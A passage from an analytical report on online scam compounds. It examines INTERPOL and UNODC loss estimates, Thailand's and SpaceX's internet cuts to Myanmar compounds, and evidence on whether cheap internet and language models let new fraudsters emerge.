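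INTERPOL found the highest concentration of scam centres in Southern and West Africa, but countries in those regions also answered its survey most often. The response rates it gives are consistent with replies from 15 countries in West Africa, 11 in Southern Africa and five each in Central and East Africa, 36 in total. If INTERPOL compared numbers of countries, Southern and West Africa would lead partly because more of their countries replied. If it compared percentages, one country's answer would change the result for East Africa by 20 percentage points.

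According to INTERPOL's 2025 announcement, cybercrime made up more than 30 per cent of reported crime in West and East Africa. In the 2026 report, the regions above 30 per cent are West and Southern Africa. The change may be due to a different group of countries answering INTERPOL's survey. East Africa is unlikely to have become much safer in a year when, by INTERPOL's account, fraud through hijacked SIM cards surged in Kenya.

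The 2026 report also states that cybercrime losses rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, and that identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. These figures almost certainly come from the two Serengeti operations. INTERPOL announced in 2024 that the earlier operation had identified more than 35,000 victims and cases linked to nearly $193 million in losses. For the later one, Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests* gives 87,858 victims and losses of $484,965,199, and CyberScoop reports the same number of victims and nearly $485 million. The report's figures match these totals rounded down. The report cites a Microsoft publication as their source, so INTERPOL's own press figures may have come back to it through Microsoft.

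The increase in victims and losses from 2024 to 2025 may show that the 2025 operation handled larger cases. One investment scheme in Zambia accounted for 65,000 of the victims and an estimated $300 million of the losses. Without it, the 2025 totals would be about 22,900 victims and $185 million, both lower than in 2024. INTERPOL's August announcement lists AI-facilitated scams among the main causes of the increase. Its 2025 account of the Zambian scheme mentions heavy advertising and several apps that victims had to download, but not AI.

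The Serengeti totals don't measure Africa's losses either. INTERPOL described the 2024 losses as worldwide, so they include money that suspects under investigation by African police took from people elsewhere. The report gives a separate estimate of at least $5 billion in direct damage to Africa in 2025, about ten times the $484 million.

### Estimates in the billions

The largest totals in news coverage come from UNODC, which estimates that fraud losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand were $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*. McPherson describes these as losses to residents, so the estimate would include an Australian's loss to a call centre in India and leave out an American's loss to a compound in Cambodia. It would stay the same if every fraudster in Cambodia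 moved to Madagascar and kept robbing the same people.

The growth in losses is also uncertain. UNODC (2024) estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023, and Thairath Online's *UN Reports Over 3.8 Trillion Baht Lost to Call Center* (2026) indicates that UNODC compares this range with the one for 2025. RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) reports, based on this comparison, that losses at least tripled. The top of the range tripled, but the lowest estimate for 2025 is only 2.4 times the highest for 2023. The 2023 estimate covered only victims in East and Southeast Asia, so some of the growth comes from adding Australia and New Zealand to the 2025 estimate.

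Surveys of the public give totals that are even further apart. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed campaign group, put losses across Asia at $688.42 billion over 12 months by scaling up the answers of 24,731 people (Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *New GASA Report Estimates $688 Billion in Scam Losses Across Asia* (2024)). Each person's answers account for an average of nearly $28 million of that total, so a few people who exaggerate can add billions. A year later, the alliance estimated losses of $23.6 billion in six Southeast Asian countries from a poll of 6,000 people (Nguyen's *Singapore scam victims lead Southeast Asia in losses, averaging $2,132 each* (2025)). Nguyen's article gives this as about $660 per adult, but that is presumably the average loss per victim, because $23.6 billion divided by $660 is about 36 million people, far fewer than the number of adults in Indonesia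 alone.

These surveys also cover many kinds of fraud besides the kind that compounds run. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), 54 per cent of victims had experienced shopping scams. These scams, in which a shop takes payment and never sends the goods, may be run from the victim's own city.

Another widely used figure is $64 billion, from the United States Institute of Peace, a research body funded by Congress. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* presents it as the amount that syndicates in Southeast Asia steal worldwide. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, presents it as global scam revenue, with $43.8 billion of it in the Mekong region. Under the first reading, the figure excludes fraud run from other parts of the world. Under the second, almost a third of scam revenue comes from outside the Mekong region, and someone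 looking for new origins would want to know where.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| UNODC, for 2023 | $18–37 billion | Losses of victims in East and Southeast Asia |
| UNODC, for 2025, as reported by Koroleva | $88.3–114.1 billion | Losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2024 | $688.42 billion | Losses across Asia, scaled up from a survey |
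| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025, as reported by Nguyen | $23.6 billion | Losses in six Southeast Asian countries, from a poll |
| US Institute of Peace, as cited by the Stimson Center | $64 billion | Money stolen worldwide by syndicates in Southeast Asia |
| The same figure, as cited by UNICRI | $64 billion | Scam revenue worldwide |

Figures like these can also change meaning as people repeat them. OECD's *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, attributes the whole $88 billion to syndicates using AI. But UNODC's estimate covers all scam losses, including those from frauds that didn't involve AI.

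### What could be counted instead

The best evidence of a change in origin would come from a random sample of victims' cases in one country, if investigators tried to trace each case to where the workers were. A corrupt police force at the origin could not keep a case out of the sample, because the sample would start with victims. Investigators in the United States, for example, could take the same number of cases every year and publish the results, including the cases they failed to solve.

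Detecting a change in a country's share of fraud would take a large sample of solved cases. If the share doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, a sample of 500 would show about 10 cases one year and 20 the next, which could plausibly be chance. A sample of 2,000 would show about 40 and then 80, which would be hard to explain by chance. Unsolved cases would still be a problem, because the groups that hide best may be concentrated in particular places.

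Trafficking records are cheaper to collect and can show when compounds move. A yearly count of where rescued workers had been held would show whether Southeast Asia's share was falling from the 74 per cent in INTERPOL's earlier figures. The workers' nationalities would not show this. UNODC has identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds, up from the 66 countries in INTERPOL's earlier count, but the increase could come from wider recruitment or better records. Job adverts can give earlier warning, because a syndicate often has to name a place of work before it opens a site there. Neither source would reveal much about people who take up fraud from home, since they don't have to be trafficked or answer a job advert to do so.

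To detect local entry, police would need to record more about each raid than the number of arrests. A standard form could list the five locations of each fraud separately, along with evidence that distinguishes an outpost from local entry, such as who paid the rent. INTERPOL could then report the share of raided sites with no outside boss, which would depend less on the number of raids than total arrests do. Police would also need to record when each site opened, because cheap internet or a syndicate's escape from a raid can explain the site only if the connection or the raid came first.

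## Does a new internet connection bring new fraud?

If fraud rises after a place gets cheap internet, that is only initial evidence that the connection caused it, because smartphones and mobile payments often arrive in the same few years and either could encourage fraud. Isolating the effect of the connection requires a comparison with a similar place that stayed offline, or a case where someone cut the connection. Thailand and SpaceX both cut off scam compounds in Myanmar in 2025, and the three views imply different outcomes for fraud afterward.

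| View | When a place gets cheap access | When somebody cuts the access |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Residents take up fraud within a few years, in most places with similar incomes | Fraud shrinks for as long as the cut lasts |
| Protection | Fraud grows only where police are weak or paid | Protected operators buy another link and carry on |
| Automation | Little changes, because a few staff with rented software can work anywhere | The few staff move, and takings barely fall |

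The internet cuts in Myanmar are a poor test of how access affects residents, though a fair one for syndicates, because a rich compound can afford a replacement link that a beginner cannot. Evidence about residents has to come from places that went online and stayed online, such as Nigeria, India and Kenya.

### Thailand's cuts at the border

In June 2023 Thailand cut electricity to several scam compounds around Myawaddy, the Myanmar town opposite Mae Sot, and soon afterwards cut their internet links. A Thai soldier said that for weeks the compounds looked idle by day but lit up at night, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar’s cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown*. The militia that controls the land had backup electricity ready, according to press reports collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

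On 5 February 2025 Thailand tried again, cutting electricity, fuel and internet to five places across the border in Myanmar. At least one town still had electricity, which residents seemed to be generating themselves, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Local business leaders expected the crackdown to reduce cross-border trade by more than 20 per cent, according to The Nation's *Thailand’s call-centre crackdown chokes trade at Myanmar borders* (2025).

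Operators replaced their lost internet connections with Starlink. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, recorded 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. Compounds were already using Starlink before the February cut, so the cut sped up an existing change. The Japan Times (2025) described a photograph showing nearly 80 dishes on one roof. It also reported that Starlink was absent from a ranking of Myanmar's internet providers before February 2025 and ranked first every day from 3 July to 1 October. Many Starlink users in Myanmar had nothing to do with fraud.

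### Fraud reports in Thailand after the cut

Thai officials credited the February cut with a sharp fall in fraud. Cases linked to call-centre gangs dropped by almost 30,000, or 29.79 per cent, between 6 February and 7 March, according to The Nation's *Call centre scams significantly decrease a month after Thailand cuts power* (2025). Those two figures are inconsistent. A 29.79 per cent fall of almost 30,000 would require about 100,000 cases to begin with, but the digital economy minister counted only 31,159 cybercrime cases in January, according to Bangkok Post's *Scam losses fall by B200m*. The total for the seven kinds of fraud that The Nation lists fell from 29,724 cases in the earlier month to 24,439 in the later one, or 18 per cent. The "almost 30,000" may be the earlier total, mistaken for the drop.

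The mix of cases also casts doubt on whether the cut caused the fall. Phone threats and investment scams, which compounds commonly run, each fell by 27 per cent. Online shopping scams fell by 21 per cent, although thieves can easily run these from inside Thailand, so a cut in Myanmar should have had little effect on them. If phone threats and investment scams would also have fallen by 21 per cent without the cut, it explains only about six percentage points of their fall. Job scams, which are also common in the compounds, fell by just 5 per cent.

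The minister gave a much larger figure for phone scams, saying complaints had fallen 67 per cent, and said that cases of all kinds had fallen by at least 20 per cent. The second claim was based on a count of 25,487 cases since 5 February, which is 18 per cent below January's total but covers an unstated number of days. If the count ran to the end of February, the daily rate rose from 1,005 cases in January to 1,062.

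Later figures show no lasting break.

| Period | Reported cases in Thailand | Cases a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 31,159 | 1,005 | Bangkok Post |
| 1 January to 24 December 2025 | 320,342 | 891 | Thairath |
| 1 to 7 February 2026 | 7,845 | 1,121 | Ngamkham |
| 21 to 27 June 2026 | 5,092 | 727 | Thairath |

The 2025 average comes from Thairath's *Updated Scam Tactics* (2025), and the weekly figures come from Ngamkham's *Online fraud rises, losses fall* (2026) and Thairath (2026). The 2026 figures are reports to the police's online system and may not be comparable with the earlier counts. Compared with the month before the cut, Thais were reporting fraud faster a year after it but more slowly by June 2026. None of these numbers includes victims outside Thailand, whom the compounds may have pursued harder as Thais became harder to reach.

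### SpaceX disables terminals

Starlink users in Myawaddy, Shwe Kokko and Wawlay began losing service on 16 October 2025, according to Mon News' *Starlink internet disrupted along Myawaddy border areas*. Within a week, SpaceX announced that it had disabled some 2,500 terminals in Myanmar, where it has no licence to operate and customers rely on smuggled equipment (Forrester, 2025, *Starlink disconnects users in Myanmar*).

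The 2,500 terminals were a large number for the industry. UNODC estimates that at least 120,000 people are trapped in Myanmar's compounds, so if all the terminals served compounds, there would be one for every 48 trapped people. But the company missed some terminals at KK Park and Deko Park, according to the Stimson Center, and operators could buy more.

Operators who moved into the mountains south of Myawaddy paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht (roughly $3,000 to $9,000 at 32 baht to the dollar) for each replacement terminal on the black market, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. The normal price was about 30,000 baht. Replacing 80 dishes on one roof would cost $240,000 to $720,000, or 8 to 24 months of the police bribe alleged at O'Smach. A compound could cover even the higher bill with one average romance-scam transfer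 from each of 160 victims, before launderers took their cut, but two people running scams from a phone could not afford it.

### The data behind the 2026 findings

In June 2026 the Associated Press and the PBS documentary series FRONTLINE published the most detailed account so far of how the scam compounds get online. The Associated Press' *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026) reports that the 25 or more compounds built since the previous autumn's crackdown are "deep inside Myanmar".

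| Finding | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US-registered companies carried one in five signals at four compounds | 202,013 device connections from several periods between February 2025 and January 2026 | Covers only devices that share their location |
| At least 25 compounds appeared or grew significantly after October 2025 | Satellite images that International Justice Mission identified and the Associated Press checked | Images alone cannot prove what a building is for |
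| At least 13 of the 25 used Starlink | A sample of device activity from 1 March to 1 June 2026 | Misses devices outside the sample |

The connection records came from the advertising industry, which collects phones' locations and internet addresses. International Justice Mission obtained them, and reporters looked up which company held each address. The Associated Press's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* lists the compounds as Tai Chang, Deko Park, KK Park and a new site near Hpakalu. The reporters removed devices they knew were committing advertising fraud, which could have distorted the sample, but warned that some probably remained.

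One signal in five is about 40,000 connections. The US companies included Cogent, AT&T, Oracle and DigitalOcean, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. Several of these companies sell server space or long-distance capacity, so a phone's traffic may have passed through them because a scammer was using a VPN. The finding matters to anyone who wants American companies to disrupt fraud, but it does not show that American companies supplied the local connections that let the compounds open.

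The count of 25 includes existing sites that grew, and the sites may not all be far inland. *Как из пустого поля за несколько месяцев вырастает мошеннический комплекс — показали спутники* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of BBC reporting on the same images, places them around Myawaddy, near the Thai border. One site gained about 24 buildings between January and April. In *Scam centres growing ‘exponentially’ despite Myanmar crackdown* (Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell, 2026), Jason Tower of GI-TOC describes compounds that are out of sight of Thailand and "operating deeper inside Myanmar". Both descriptions could be accurate for sites in a valley a few miles beyond the border hills.

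Building had also continued through the Thai cut. C4ADS found that 14 of 21 compounds near Myawaddy were new or had expanded during 2025, according to PBS. Myanmar Witness, which has identified more than 137 suspected sites in Myanmar and the wider region, saw what looked like Starlink dishes at a compound that grew between April and November that year. The cuts did not make the business unprofitable, though the compounds might have grown even faster with their Thai cables intact.

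Satellite internet did give syndicates more places to operate. The mountains south of Myawaddy had no basic phone or internet service when the syndicates arrived, so a large fraud operation could hardly have worked there without a satellite connection. Tower also described mobile camps of temporary buildings, generators and satellite links that operators can dismantle when soldiers approach. This is the strongest evidence from Myanmar for the access view, but it concerns syndicates displaced from other sites. Some devices that were active at KK Park shortly before the October raids turned up at Hpakalu in January.

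### The cut-offs of 2026 and their cost to civilians

SpaceX imposed wider restrictions on 2 July 2026 on terminals that were outside the country of their service plan or had roamed for too long. Telecommunications experts attributed the move partly to scam syndicates and partly to lobbying by the regulator under Myanmar's military government, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. SpaceX ended its global roaming service on 17 August.

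By then, according to residents who spoke to Burma News International, syndicates south of Myawaddy had returned to fibre-optic cable, now laid from Myawaddy to the foot of Mount Mulayit. One resident said that a Starlink connection could "barely support two phones". The cable passes the headquarters of the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, the armed group that controls the area. The accounts are anonymous, and the reporters could not confirm a rumour that the line crosses Thai territory. If the accounts are right, the operators' protectors allowed the cable as well as shielding them from raids, since nobody could run one through that territory against the armed group's wishes. This is consistent with the protection view.

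Civilians have fewer substitutes for Starlink. About 13 million people in Myanmar rely on it, often sharing one terminal among 100 users for about $120 a month, according to Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink’s Policy*. Athan, a Myanmar free-expression group, estimates that more than 20 per cent of the country's terminals lost service between June and October 2026. On 7 November aircraft bombed a village in Sagaing region and killed 11 people, four of them children. A resident told reporters that resistance forces had learned of the attack beforehand but could not warn the village because it had no Starlink connection, according to Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026). Other villages depend on someone with a connection to relay alerts by walkie-talkie to loudspeakers, according to Freeman and Aung Naing Soe's *In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink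 cuts* (2026).

In July, 255 civil society groups asked SpaceX to cut off the syndicates instead of whole areas, arguing that blanket cuts did not deter criminals, according to Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*. The record so far supports them. A targeted cut would still make a compound more expensive to run, and it would do less harm to everyone else.

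### Places where residents took up fraud

Outsiders brought online fraud to Myanmar. The best-known places where residents took it up themselves are in West Africa, India and East Africa. There are no yearly counts of fraudsters, so only rough dates are available for when this happened.

| Place | Cheaper connection | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Internet cafés from about 2000; five undersea cables in 2010–2015; smartphones in the 2010s | Advance-fee letters by the 1980s |
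| Jamtara, eastern India | Cheap mobile data from September 2016 | Callers posing as bank staff by about 2015 |
| Mewat, south of Delhi | Cheap mobile data from September 2016 | Fake gold sold face to face before then; online fraud prominent by about 2020 |
| Kenya | M-Pesa mobile money in March 2007; first undersea fibre-optic cable in 2009 | Fraud by text message and phone call after M-Pesa spread |

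Fraud in Nigeria is much older than mass internet access there. Internet cafés let people email the kinds of offers that others had once sent by post, and smartphones moved the work from cafés into homes. New cables in the next decade improved the supply, and growth in Nigeria's international bandwidth rose from 48 to 70 per cent, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2025). ITIF also cites an estimate that doubling a country's bandwidth cuts the price of mobile broadband by up to 21 per cent. Cheaper access probably made an existing trade larger and easier to join.

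Even large cable projects reached few people at first. *Telecommunication Submarine-Cable Deployment and the Digital Divide in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a study of 46 countries, found that three cables that companies laid along Africa's coasts in 2009 and 2010 raised the share of people online in sub-Saharan Africa by three percentage points. That almost doubled the share, but only to about 6 or 7 per cent, too low to call affordable access common.

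New undersea cables were followed by more fraud in some countries than in others. Kenya and Tanzania got theirs within about a year of Nigeria and Ghana, and English is widely used in Kenya too. But Nigeria and Ghana are among the top 15 countries in the World Cybercrime Index, while Kenya and Tanzania are not. Madagascar had an undersea cable for about 15 years before Chui's team started work in Antananarivo. Nigeria's much larger population accounts for some of the difference, but the country also had an older generation of fraudsters who could teach newcomers, introduce them to launderers and vouch for them.

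The comparison is cleaner in India because data prices fell nationwide at once. The mobile operator Jio launched in September 2016 with months of free data, and its rivals had to cut their prices. Fraud in Jamtara had started before then because it needed only cheap calls and SIM cards, and police from other states were already making arrests there. Mewat better fits the view that internet access brings new fraud. After data became cheap, swindlers there moved on to fake adverts on online marketplaces and sextortion by video call, which require a data connection.

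But only a few of India's nearly 800 districts became notorious for online fraud. In Mewat and Jamtara, people who already knew how to swindle strangers taught relatives and neighbours. Mewat also lies across three states, which makes it harder for any one police force to pursue suspects. In 2016 India also launched an instant payment system, and that November the government withdrew most of the country's banknotes, which pushed many inexperienced people into paying by phone. Fraudsters therefore gained cheap data and new victims in the same year, so comparisons over time within India cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

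In Kenya the payment system mattered more than the internet. M-Pesa works through text menus on a basic phone, so a thief and a victim can both be offline. Thieves could not rob mobile-money accounts before the accounts existed, so the rise in this fraud after M-Pesa launched in 2007 is nearly useless as evidence about internet access. Criminals who hijacked SIM cards there in 2025 were attacking a service that had existed for 18 years.

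### Studies that try to isolate the effect

There is related research, but there seems to be no published study of whether broadband, 3G coverage or undersea cables increase the number of people in an area who commit online fraud.

The closest evidence is from China. In *Internet technology and regional financial fraud*, Xue, Wang and Wei (2023) compared cities that joined a government broadband programme, which began in 2014, with cities that did not. They counted financial fraud cases in a national database of court judgments and concluded that better internet caused a significant increase. The effect remained when they tested whether the government had picked unusual cities and whether the internet had made fraud easier to report.

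The number of court cases in a Chinese city doesn't necessarily show how much fraud is run from there, because a court can try a fraud where the victim lost the money as well as where the offender worked. A city could have more cases because its residents spent more time online and met more fraudsters from elsewhere. Xue and colleagues identify trust as an important mechanism, which also points towards an effect on victims. Court judgments, like arrests, depend on how hard the police look for fraud.

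In the United States, by contrast, broadband reduced crime overall, though its effect on more severe offences was not statistically significant. Masiero (2023), in *Broadband Internet and Crime*, used state figures from 2000 to 2012 and technical factors that affected how fast broadband spread but should not have affected crime directly. The proposed reason for the drop is that people stayed at home with their computers and off the streets. This finding mostly concerns offline crime in a rich country, so it offers little guidance on whether a young man in a newly connected town will try romance scams.

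A better test could use a method from economists' research on jobs. Undersea cables reached African countries at different times, and towns near the overland network gained more from them than more distant towns. Researchers could compare how often traced frauds led to each kind of town before and after the cable arrived. But few police forces trace enough cases to supply the data, and the research on jobs shows that even a good outcome measure might not be enough.

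### Honest work as a competing effect

Cheap internet also gives people other ways to earn a living. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2017) found that the arrival of the cables led to large increases in employment across 12 countries. Less educated workers gained too, and the study found little sign that jobs were merely moving from one place to another. If that is right, new connections make fraud possible but also less attractive, because people have more chance of finding other work.

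Roodman's comment on that research, *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2024), found that most of the results did not hold up under reasonable changes to the method. They depended on how the study placed survey respondents on the map and on its definition of a connected area, which was too narrow for most of the data to distinguish. A change of satellite in 2009 also affected the night-time light readings used to measure economic activity. The cables may still have created jobs, but the size of the gain is unknown.

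In the invented town, fraudsters made a profit of 15 after cheap access arrived, assuming their time was still worth 20. If the same connections let them earn 35 from honest work, that profit would disappear. Legal jobs in online gambling may have had this effect in Armenia. Internet access is most likely to lead to local fraud where it spreads faster than legal online work and where someone nearby already knows how to commit fraud.

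## Do language models remove the language barrier?

A beginner with a new internet connection and a cousin who knows the trade still has to write to people with money, many of whom read only languages the beginner does not know. Supporters of the access view answer that a language model can do the writing, which combines two claims. The first is that fraudsters can now reach victims whose language they do not speak, which changes where the victims live. The second is that people with little English or French can now become fraudsters, which would change where fraud starts. A compound in Cambodia that uses translation software to defraud Poles supports only the first claim.

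### One worker and 17 countries

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the Indian man whose records list some 50,000 targets in a month, speaks Malayalam, the main language of Kerala. In the compound he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and had four days to make each target fall in love with her. His targets lived in at least 17 countries, according to the Associated Press, and included a pastry chef in Turkey, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a building painter in Germany, a port officer in Argentina and a dairy farmer in Georgia.

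Most of the 50,000 must have received little more than a greeting from Ella. At about 100 conversations a shift, Koorimannil could have held only about 3,000 in a month, or 6 per cent of the total, even if each had lasted just one day. The 17 countries may not have required 17 languages, since a Singaporean, for example, would normally write to strangers in English. But a romance in English would probably not have worked on a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, and nobody could hold 100 conversations a shift while translating with a dictionary.

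Software such as KT Smart Translation lets scam workers message people whose language they don't speak. It is one of the tools that Di Girolamo examined after scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines named them. It connects to Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Papago, a South Korean service, which together cover more than 100 languages. A worker logs in to accounts on up to 14 platforms and reads and answers messages through the translator. The program can also translate saved chats into Chinese so that Chinese-speaking bosses can follow what their workers are telling people. It includes a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and another that searches the web, for workers who have to answer a technical question mid-conversation.

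A second product, SCRM Champion, came from a company called 007TG. In 2024 somebody apparently connected with the company advertised for a freelance engineer to build it. The requirements included automatic translation of text and audio messages, and translation of messages back into the original language, presumably to catch mistakes. They also included an option to send a draft to "customer service" for checking before the target saw it. So at least one seller did not expect its customers to trust machine translation on its own.

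Both sellers advertised to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and an honest exporter could use many of the same features. 007TG began in 2017, and Di Girolamo concludes that it was probably the same business as HiSeven, a Singaporean marketing company that signed a memorandum with Alibaba Cloud in 2024. KT is harder to trace. Its advertising names a Singaporean company that is not in Singapore's register, its testimonials look fake, and it takes payment in cryptocurrency.

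Some of the buyers were large operations. TRM Labs traced payments and found that scammers who bought the two sets of tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars, according to the Associated Press. That figure is the buyers' income and does not measure how much the software added to it. A syndicate with several hundred workers would have earned a good deal without any translator. Criminal gangs use other, similar translation and reply software, which Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*.

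Google has offered free machine translation since 2006, long before ChatGPT. Language models mainly add tone and context. They can make a message sound affectionate or professional, and they can draft the next reply from what the victim has just written. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said they drafted replies this way daily. Jack Stubbs, who leads OpenAI's scam investigations, calls basic translation the most common misuse his team sees from scammers. He describes the change as "an evolution rather than a revolution" in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*.

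### Languages that used to protect people

If software has let fraudsters work in languages they don't know, fraud should have risen most where language used to keep foreigners out. Japan is the usual example, because few outsiders write convincing Japanese. The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, an industry body, has published yearly counts of the phishing reports it receives.

| Year | Phishing reports in Japan | Change on the year before |
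|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 225,000 | |
| 2021 | about 527,000 | +134% |
| 2022 | about 969,000 | +84% |
| 2023 | about 1,196,000 | +23% |
| 2024 | about 1,718,000 | +44% |

Reports rose almost eightfold in four years, but they grew fastest before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The largest absolute rise, about 522,000, came in 2024. That could support the AI explanation, but the trend was already steep and might have produced the rise anyway. Phishing is also a weak test of language skill, because a thief can copy a real bank message word for word and may not need to write any Japanese. A single campaign that sends millions of emails can also greatly increase the count.

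Business email fraud is a better test, because the thief has to write something that fits a particular company. Proofpoint, which sells email security, reported in its 2024 *State of the Phish* that attempts had risen in a year by 35 per cent in Japan, 31 per cent in South Korea and 29 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, while fewer organisations worldwide reported any. It suggested that language and culture had protected these countries until generative AI arrived. The timing fits, but much business in the Emirates is done in English, so the loss of a language barrier can hardly explain a rise there nearly as large as South Korea's. Proofpoint also picked out three countries where attempts had grown, and some countries would show growth in any year.

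There is direct evidence that somebody in Cambodia used a model to write Japanese. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a banned group of accounts that were translating and generating short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. Meta had found related activity that seemed to come from a newly opened compound. The case shows how a new compound can target Japanese victims early on, but not how many it robbed.

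There is less evidence on the Nordic countries, and it is more ambiguous. The adverts that UNODC collected sought speakers of Swedish and Norwegian, so syndicates were interested in victims there and apparently thought it worth finding people who spoke the languages.

A cleaner test would compare two types of fraud within one country. A bank could sort its Finnish customers' losses into frauds that needed a long conversation and frauds that needed only a copied message. If language models had removed the barrier, conversational frauds should have grown faster than copied-message frauds after 2022, and by more than conversational frauds grew in English-speaking countries over the same years. Better reporting or more online shopping would tend to raise both types, so the comparison would remove much of their influence.

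### Newcomers who need a model to write

Evidence that AI has created new fraudsters might come from the arrest, in a provincial town, of someone with little schooling and no outside boss, whose chat records show that a model wrote every message. OpenAI's published cases are the most promising place to look for it, because the company can see what people ask its models to do.

The closest match is in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025). In a task scam, the victim gets a well-paid online job and then has to pay to collect the supposed earnings. The accounts in this case translated short comments between Urdu and English, as one would expect from an Urdu speaker targeting English-speaking victims. The user could also have been an English speaker writing to people in Pakistan. The activity seemed to come from Cambodia, so the user was most likely working for an existing operation.

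OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes another task scam, with recruitment messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. This scam, too, was highly centralised and probably Cambodian. Swahili and Kinyarwanda are languages of East and Central Africa, where millions of people have come online in the last decade, but here their speakers appear as possible victims of a foreign operation.

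OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the latest case, a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city that reporters have often linked to scam compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to translate both their messages to targets and messages between staff. They ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation frauds at once, and may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

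All four cases lead back to Cambodia, which had a large fraud industry before ChatGPT existed. This is only limited evidence that newcomers are not using AI, because OpenAI's investigators follow leads and patterns. They began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp. One person in a small town who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email leaves no such pattern, and can use a different company's model or a free translator. The cases do show that the best-documented users of AI translation are syndicates.

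Di Girolamo's findings have a similar limit, since they don't show that a worker with poor English could have set up alone. KT's menus come in more than a dozen languages, most of them from Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Horn of Africa, so somebody evidently expected users who read those languages. These users could be independent fraudsters in, say, Ethiopia or Somalia, but the program's chatbots answer in Chinese by default, so they are more likely to be trafficked or hired workers in Chinese-run sites. Di Girolamo argues that operators can now recruit people regardless of their language skills. If so, syndicates have a wider choice of staff, and workers with poor English may be more useful to them than before.

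The case in Antananarivo is a small test of whether language models have made English skills unnecessary. If they had, Chui could have hired Malagasy workers, who lived nearby and mostly speak Malagasy and French. The five workers charged with him all come from African countries where English is an official language. Those five may not be representative of his workers, and he may have chosen foreigners without papers because they are easier to control than locals. Still, the case does not support the idea that the syndicate thought software could replace its workers' English skills in 2025.

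The language barrier may also have kept out fewer people than the argument assumes. In much of Africa, schools teach in English, French or Portuguese, and an urban school-leaver can often write one of them well enough to start a conversation. Mobile-money fraud usually needs no translation. The new fraudsters AI could enable are people with little schooling in newly connected places who want to defraud foreigners, and they are also the least likely to know a launderer.

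### Who sees the mistakes

How much a model helps such a person depends partly on how well it handles their own language. Researchers have tested this mainly with comprehension and reasoning questions. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on three sets of questions that people had translated into 17 African languages. The models scored much lower than on the same questions in English or French. GPT-4o scored highest, and the best model that anyone can download scored less than two-thirds as much. Larger models often did better when the researchers translated the questions into English first. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) covered 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task and also found large gaps between English and African languages. The gaps tended to be larger for languages with less written text to learn from.

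Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones have probably closed part of the gap, especially in widely written languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Amharic. A model that fails a mathematics question in Yoruba can still write a passable greeting, so the scores suggest which languages models handle poorly, but not how convincing a fraudulent message would be.

Language models' weakness in languages such as Hausa matters less when the fraudster speaks the weaker language than when the victim does. If a Hausa speaker uses a model to court an American, the model has to understand Hausa, but it writes to the victim in English, its strongest language. When the American replies, only the fraudster sees any clumsy Hausa, which causes a little confusion. If a scam compound in Cambodia uses the same model to court someone in northern Nigeria, the clumsy Hausa goes straight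 to the victim, who may notice it and block the number.

Language models' poor quality in African languages therefore protects African victims from foreign fraudsters more than it keeps African beginners out of foreign markets. This favours the access view, whose supporters can say that a model need only grasp the gist of Hausa for a Hausa speaker to profit from it. Misunderstandings still matter in romance-baiting, where a victim expects the other person to remember a sister's illness or catch a joke. A fraudster who cannot read the English has no way to notice the model's mistakes.

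The recruitment messages in Swahili and Kinyarwanda don't show that language models have removed the language barrier for conversations. A sender can have a speaker check one short message and then send it to 100,000 people, so the checking takes almost no work per target. The replies in a conversation are new each time, so a speaker would have to check them separately.

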